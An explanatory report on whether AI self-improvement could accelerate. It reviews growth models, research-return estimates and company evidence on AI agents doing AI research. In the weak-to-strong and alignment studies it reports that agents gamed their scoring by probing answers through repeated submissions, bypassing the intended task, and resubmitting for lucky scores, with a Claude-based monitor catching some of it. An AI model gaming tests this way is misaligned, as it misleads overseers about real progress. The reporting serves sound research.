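A fully automated research programme still slows down at r = 0.7, but it accelerates at r = 1.5. In the second case, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes about 0.794 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit within about 58 months (12 ÷ (1 − 0.794)).

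One can take the model seriously without believing that software quality could become infinite. Many growth formulas work well for a while and then fail near some limit. Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1. The dispute is over how far progress would go before then.

The formula also treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI companies build models one at a time. In Ord's example, capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If improvement is continuous, capability becomes infinite after one year. If each generation takes a year to build, its values in successive generations are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date.

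Capability could become infinite only if the time between generations shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord considers this highly unlikely. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can also keep improving a model after its main training. A minimum generation time wouldn't rule out acceleration, since a single three-month generation could contain several doublings.

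### Estimates of the return to research

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues count these diminishing returns among the main forces working against an explosion, but they think AI software may be different. They rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

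Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general formula, r = λ/β, where λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. On average across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

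A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Ord explains that economic models of research usually assume a λ of 1 or less because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives a tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17. Progress would still accelerate, but the date depends on an assumption that the data barely support.

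The estimates of r are very uncertain. Their 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area, which could make the estimates too high or too low.

The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to research may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning and better scaffolds, and this omission would make them too low.

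Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year:

ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

This puts the return exactly on the dividing line, but other assumptions are reasonable. The estimates they review include efficiency growing 2.5 times a year for pre-training at the largest scale and ten times a year for the whole training process. If effort still triples, the first gives a return of about 0.8 and the second about 2.1. Their measure of effort also includes computing power, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

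### The steps people still do

The formula above assumed that AI does all the research. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the remaining part comes to dominate. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does a share p of the work and does it s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of that work ten times faster. The project then takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5. That cap would rise to 20 if people had only 5 days' work left to do, and to 100 if they had one.

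The objection is strong against the claim that progress will be explosive once AI does most of the work. It is weaker if automation keeps advancing, because halving the human share of the work doubles the cap on the speedup. People whose other work AI has taken over can also help with the remaining steps, but only if many people can work on those steps at the same time.

In the economic model in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, tasks that only people can do hold back growth, but automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. A feedback loop only just strong enough to produce explosive growth could take many decades to do so. Chan and colleagues cite research with a similar result but call it indirect evidence, partly because it covers hardware as well as software. They know of no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

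Cunningham and colleagues find a similar cap within training. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the computing power needed for training to 55% of the original amount, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved process needed no computing power at all, training would only be twice as efficient.

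A company in this position would see a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that ends once AI has exhausted the easy part. A low ceiling on possible improvement has the same effect. If a kernel already runs at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed.

### Whether research labour can replace computing power

Millions of AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. That shows how much OpenAI valued experiments, but not how well it could have done with fewer.

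In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve, and when it is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. In the following example, labour and computing power start with equal weight in research, and only the workforce grows.

| Growth in the AI workforce | Research output if σ = 0.5 | Research output if σ = 1 | Research output if σ = 2 |
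|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |

With σ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would only double research output. At 2, they could accelerate it enormously.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ at AI companies from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that software alone couldn't drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

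Better algorithms don't necessarily solve this problem, because they make the large training runs more efficient as well as the experiments. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least 1% as large as the final run. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a company can use the same compute to run experiments that are effectively ten times larger, but its final run is also effectively ten times larger, so the number of useful experiments stays the same.

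Companies already predict the performance of large models from small ones, though, and better research might improve those predictions. If small experiments could reliably show what would work at full scale, labour could replace much of the computing power that research needs. It is unclear from published data how much it could replace.

Some algorithms also pay off only on large computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and small ones when they don't. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

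C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 60 to 100 raises C from 6,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to 1,000, has no effect until the company gets more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because computing power was growing, which gave them little reason to look for other kinds. An AI workforce with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for those other kinds.

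Better AI brings in revenue, which a company can spend on more chips to improve the AI further. This economic loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. It is slower than the software loop because it requires making chips and building data centres.

### Training on a model's own output

Good data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. AI systems can write their own training data, but training on it can make them worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

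Sampling is part of the cause. Suppose a particular word makes up one in every thousand words of a text collection. A model learns that frequency perfectly, then generates 1,000 words, each drawn independently, as the only training data for its successor. There is a 37% chance that the rare word doesn't appear, in which case neither the successor nor any later generation can learn it. Over many generations, uncommon facts and expressions disappear and the output becomes more uniform.

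This is a serious objection to a loop that replaces its data with raw model output in each generation. Developers can largely avoid the problem by keeping the original data and adding to it. They can also check what the model produces, as reinforcement learning does in mathematics and programming. The checker removes most of the failures, so the successor no longer learns from an unfiltered sample of the model's output.

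The fourth premise therefore depends on how much of AI research has a good checker. Chan and colleagues argue that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to training helps, but that fields such as biology may rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Even in AI research, a quick test can be misleading, such as when an agent raises a benchmark score by luck.

Because of this difference between fields, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could become much better at optimising code and proving theorems while its progress in messier work barely changed. They consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, although a narrow system might also discover a method that helps everywhere,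 such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and METR (2026) wants to know whether to expect that growth to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues address this by asking when AI would accelerate its own progress with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

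return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the first at 1, as above. They estimate the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

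The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated it. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

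They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They describe the calculation as very rough, and modest changes to its inputs can reverse the result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 17%, above the original 15% threshold.

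Errors in the other direction are just as plausible. Engineers who write code four times as fast raise total research effort by less than fourfold, and possibly by much less, because research also depends on experiments that run no faster than before.

Chan and colleagues also judge that AI hasn't reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on the analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, so their agreement isn't a second measurement. In August 2025, forecasters were cautious about a related question, whether growth in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Experts gave a median probability of 20%, and a group of forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

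Better measurements would need data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. They also suggest a cheap survey in which managers estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show how well researchers and computing power can replace each other.

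But more data might not end the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. Experts with different views also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same measurements differently. Toner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

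### Full autonomy or enough automation

Much of the public discussion is about full autonomy, as in Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

Self-improvement could accelerate without full autonomy if better AI increased total research effort by enough to outweigh diminishing returns. If people still did 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 20 times, but research at that pace would still make a year's progress in less than three weeks. The speed-up would eventually level off unless the human share kept shrinking or people did their part faster.

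Full automation simplifies the mathematics and removes the cap, but it isn't enough to make self-improvement accelerate. If r were 0.7, each improvement would take longer than the last, even if AI systems did all of the research.

The argument also doesn't depend on who directs the work. Suppose people at a company choose every research goal, write every test and decide which models to train, while AI agents do the rest. If the people's part takes little time, the company could pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration even though its work remained human-directed tuning. Conversely, an agent that rewrites its own scaffold without permission might never come close to that threshold.

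## What language models can do as AI researchers

Self-improvement can accelerate only if AI systems can do enough AI research to outweigh diminishing returns. Language models already do some of this work better than skilled people, and some of it badly. Their performance depends largely on how much people have decided before the model starts. Some tests give a model a precise goal and an automatic score, while others give it only a research question.

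### Tasks with a fixed goal

In Anthropic's training-code task, Claude rewrites a small model's training program to make it run faster. The task leaves few decisions to Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

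These figures depend heavily on the starting code. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original program ran at less than 2% of the speed it could reach, and code that engineers have already optimised can be sped up much less. Anthropic warns against treating the figure as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more useful because they all did the same task. In less than a year, Claude went from a little below the human result to far above it.

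Choosing training data gives an agent more to decide. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to improve small language models in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science at the same time. An agent searches Hugging Face, a public library of datasets and models, and selects up to 40,000 examples. It also picks some settings, such as the learning rate. A fixed program trains the model and gives the agent the model's answers and scores on five practice tests. The agent revises the data and tries again, for five rounds in all. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, measures whether the model has improved.

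Three agents each worked on three models with between 3 and 7 billion weights. These are the average results on the unseen tests, using the version of each model that did best in practice:

| Agent | Change in points | Change relative to the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | +2.3 | +9.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 | +3.1% |
| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.3 | +2.9% |

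CheetahClaw lowered the average score but still shows a relative gain, because the relative figure gives more weight to subjects in which a model started with a low score. The largest relative gain was in medicine, where one model's score rose from 23.65% to 38.46%. That model had often failed to end its answer with an option letter, so some of the gain came from learning the answer format.

The agents also struggled to keep their gains. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the best practice score came before the last round. A dataset that helps with medicine can make a model worse at mathematics, and mathematics scores usually fell. Agents tended to choose the same datasets whichever model they were training, which suggests they were choosing out of habit instead of considering what would help each model.

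The harness also made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues ran one DeepSeek model in three harnesses, the average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. Each figure comes from a single run, but the spread is wider than the gap between the agents in the main experiment. A low score may therefore reflect a poor harness as much as a weak model.

### Problems with a clear score and an open method

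In the safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), Claude-powered agents had to find their own method for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for the difficulty people would have in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher, a model with half a billion weights, judged which of two chatbot replies was better and made many mistakes. The student, with 4 billion weights, had to learn from those judgements without seeing the correct answers.

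The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.75, kept only the half of the teacher's judgements that best fitted how the student already grouped similar examples.

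The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage as researchers. The agents worked for many more hours, while the two people tuned published methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this. An agent could find the correct answer to one question by submitting the whole test twice, changing only that answer, and seeing which version scored higher. On a coding version of the problem, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the teacher and the student unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

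Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best method worked on coding. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they set it up badly, since they tried only one way of asking the model for its preferences. Still, the study gives much stronger evidence that agents can raise a score on small models than that their methods work on large ones.

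In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Anthropic presents the work as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. The agent could then train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it made the trained model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

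Each method's score combined its results on three to five safety tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. If a method closes 40% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing the behaviour on only some of the tests.

The agents' leading methods beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten behaviours. The improvements held on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

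The people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. For these reasons, Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

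The two studies had different results on whether agents need people to suggest where to look. In the weak-to-strong project, agents did much better when each began with a different, loosely described research direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. In the later study, starting from a researcher's idea made no difference, based on 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. The later agents used a newer model and shared a literature review, either of which might explain the different result. They still converged on familiar methods, and 98% of their proposals for one behaviour used the same basic technique, but their scores still rose.

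An automatic monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor also used Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the model does not recognise.

Another experiment came closer to AI building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts. The model trained on its best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, and the early model had already received some safety training. People had also decided which ten behaviours the audit covered.

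Many safety problems have no such audit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer could then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. Success on ten behaviours that researchers already know how to measure does little to protect against this false confidence.

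### Choosing what to do next

Research requires a long series of small decisions about what to try next. To test this judgement, Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. Anthropic then gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

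The judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't show that Claude now has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

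Suppose a researcher chooses badly at one moment in ten and well at the rest. If the judge prefers the model at 64% of the bad moments and 20% of the good ones, it prefers the model about 24% of the time overall. Nobody knows the real proportion of bad moments, so neither of Anthropic's figures shows how often the judge would prefer the model overall.

The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's. This probably favours the model when the researcher's choice failed and counts against it when the choice succeeded. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either percentage alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

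### Two unpublished research questions

Picking a good next step is only part of running a research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for analysing tables expects.

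Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and request reviews from AI tools. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier work, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and each found something interesting in the results.

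They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and they gave up on those ideas too soon. One agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other tried six ways to build a detector and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it was looking for didn't exist. The reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

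The AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The two agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, although they needed to run a better experiment or start over. Both finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that could produce an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have released the reviews and some of the agents' work so that others can check their interpretation.

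The causes of these failures may apply to other agents too. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and many of the same problems appeared. This agent did better in using a real dataset that fitted the question, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days and again ran experiments that were too small. Newer models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they couldn't use Fable 5 in this study because Anthropic had limited its ability to do AI research.

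### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, but it is modest enough to fit the other evidence. The agents that failed to write a good paper could probably have done many of the separate tasks if someone else had planned the project.

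People still direct that work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers are giving agents longer and more complex tasks, often running several agents at once, but that the agents rarely do high-level planning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Anthropic publishes a related measure, the share of coding sessions in which Claude clearly succeeds without needing correction, as judged by another Claude model. For the most open-ended tasks, this share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, Claude had to work out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It traced the crashes to a debugging setting in about two hours, when a person would normally have taken two or three days. The task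 was open-ended because nobody knew the cause, but it was easy to tell when Claude had solved it. It is much harder to check whether a research paper has answered its question.

### Decisions that people still make

| Test | What people decided | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program, the goal and the checks | How to rewrite the code |
| ParetoRSI-Gym | The subjects, tests and training program | Which data and settings to use |
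| Weak-to-strong supervision | The problem, the score and some broad directions | Methods and experiments |
| Ten unwanted behaviours | The behaviours, tests and rules | Methods and, in most runs, directions |
| Next research step | The investigation and the moments to test | One suggested step |
| Unpublished papers | The question, budget and standard of publication | The research plan, and when the evidence was good enough |

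In the tests with an automatic score, people chose the problem and defined success before the agents started. People also had to check whether a high score meant anything, for example by trying a method on new data or looking for signs of cheating. In the last test, the agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment was convincing and when to abandon an idea, and they made these decisions worst.

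It is unclear how much these gaps would slow AI research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good taste in problems, since a large group could try many directions and keep whatever works. That requires a score that separates good results from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on research that lacks such a score.

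As agents take over more of the experiments, designing the score they are judged by becomes a larger part of the human researcher's job. Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in safety research. They tried to make their own tests resistant to cheating, but the agents still found several ways around them.

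## How much AI speeds up the companies that build it

A model can make one program run 52 times faster but barely change how soon its developer finishes the next model. Measuring how much AI speeds up a company would require comparing it with one that had the same staff, chips and ideas but no AI. No such company exists, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. They have based their estimates on the amount of code engineers merge, what staff say, the share of tasks that AI leads and how quickly the finished models improve. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic.

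### Code written by Claude

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. This share doesn't measure how much faster the company works. If Claude wrote all the code but engineers spent as long checking it as they would have spent writing it, the company would be no faster.

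Code output per engineer is somewhat more informative. Anthropic reports that it stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Another passage in the same post gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but the two baselines can't both be exactly right, because output had already risen in 2025.

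Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

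Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic wouldn't have had anyone spend that long on those errors, so Claude didn't save four years of work on the next model. The fixes were useful, but probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

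### From lines of code to research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much more research people produce when they write eight times as much code. He used a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, which combines code and all other research work:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. With M at 8, he estimates that research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

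That estimate depends heavily on β. The same formula would give 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

The estimate depends much less on how easily code can replace other research work. Kwa tested this by varying the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two. When σ is high, researchers respond to cheaper code by spending more of their day coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise. When σ is low, they shift their time to the other work that limits their progress, and each hour of coding must have become far more productive to produce the same rise.

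| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Overall researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes, partly because M = 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4. To a first approximation, the effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e². If code output reached 20 times its old level, the estimate would change by roughly 40% for each change of 1 in σ, by the same approximation. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting how its researchers now divide their time, since each value of σ implies a different share of time spent coding.

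Kwa takes several objections seriously. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic were 1.83, the central estimate, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4. Another objection is that AI may help less with important code, such as the code for a large experiment, than with throwaway scripts. Allowing for that difference alone gives 2.33 to 2.66, and allowing for both objections gives 1.84 to 2.08.

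People also use AI to write things of little value, such as a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. The formula assumes that researchers spend their time where it does the most good, but some may code more because coding with AI is fun.

The estimate assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning or writing up results. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely, though he notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

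### From faster researchers to faster progress

A researcher who gets through 2.83 times as much work doesn't make the company's models improve 2.83 times as fast, because experiments still need chips. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research:

research speed-up = labour speed-up^0.55 × growth in experiment computing^0.45

With no extra computing, Kwa's 2.83-fold labour speed-up makes research 1.77 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. On this view, a fourfold labour speed-up makes research 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. By the same method, Kwa's figure makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

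The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold labour speed-up would make overall progress about 1.35 times as fast at the low end of that range and about 2.1 times as fast at the high end.

### Asking the staff

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

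"Four times as productive" can still mean different things. Suppose an analyst uses Claude to make ten charts in an hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. Without Claude, the analyst would have made only the one chart that mattered. Claude sped up the work done tenfold, but the analyst might have been nearly as useful without it. Redwood Research prefers to ask how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be equally productive. Its own guess for Mythos Preview, made with low confidence, was about 1.55 times.

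The difference affects how much AI must help before progress doubles. In the system card, the technical report released with Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If the observed gain is fourfold, the required gain would be fortyfold. Redwood Research estimates that the required gain is about 5.3-fold and suggests that Anthropic publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it.

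METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research. It found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said the report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but its reasons were its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research.

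People often misjudge their own speed. In an earlier METR study, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with AI tools, so Anthropic's staff may not make the same error, but the study shows that people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers. If the twelvefold gain were accurate, progress would be about three times as fast by Redwood Research's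 method.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company published in September 2026, tries to measure how far Claude has taken over research and development work. At level 4 of the index, Claude "leads" the work while people still supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

Claude models also did the rating, which is a weakness because they might overstate Claude's role. But any constant error must be small, because the index was below 1% in February. If the raters had always mistaken 10% of human-led work for Claude-led work, the index would have started near 10%. The rise is therefore probably real, unless Anthropic started classifying different work or the raters became more likely to overstate Claude's role.

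The share also depends on how tasks are sampled and weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 would each take a person one hour, while the other 74 would each take eight. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the work measured in human hours. Anyone comparing the index with a similar figure from another company would need to know how both companies sampled and weighted their tasks.

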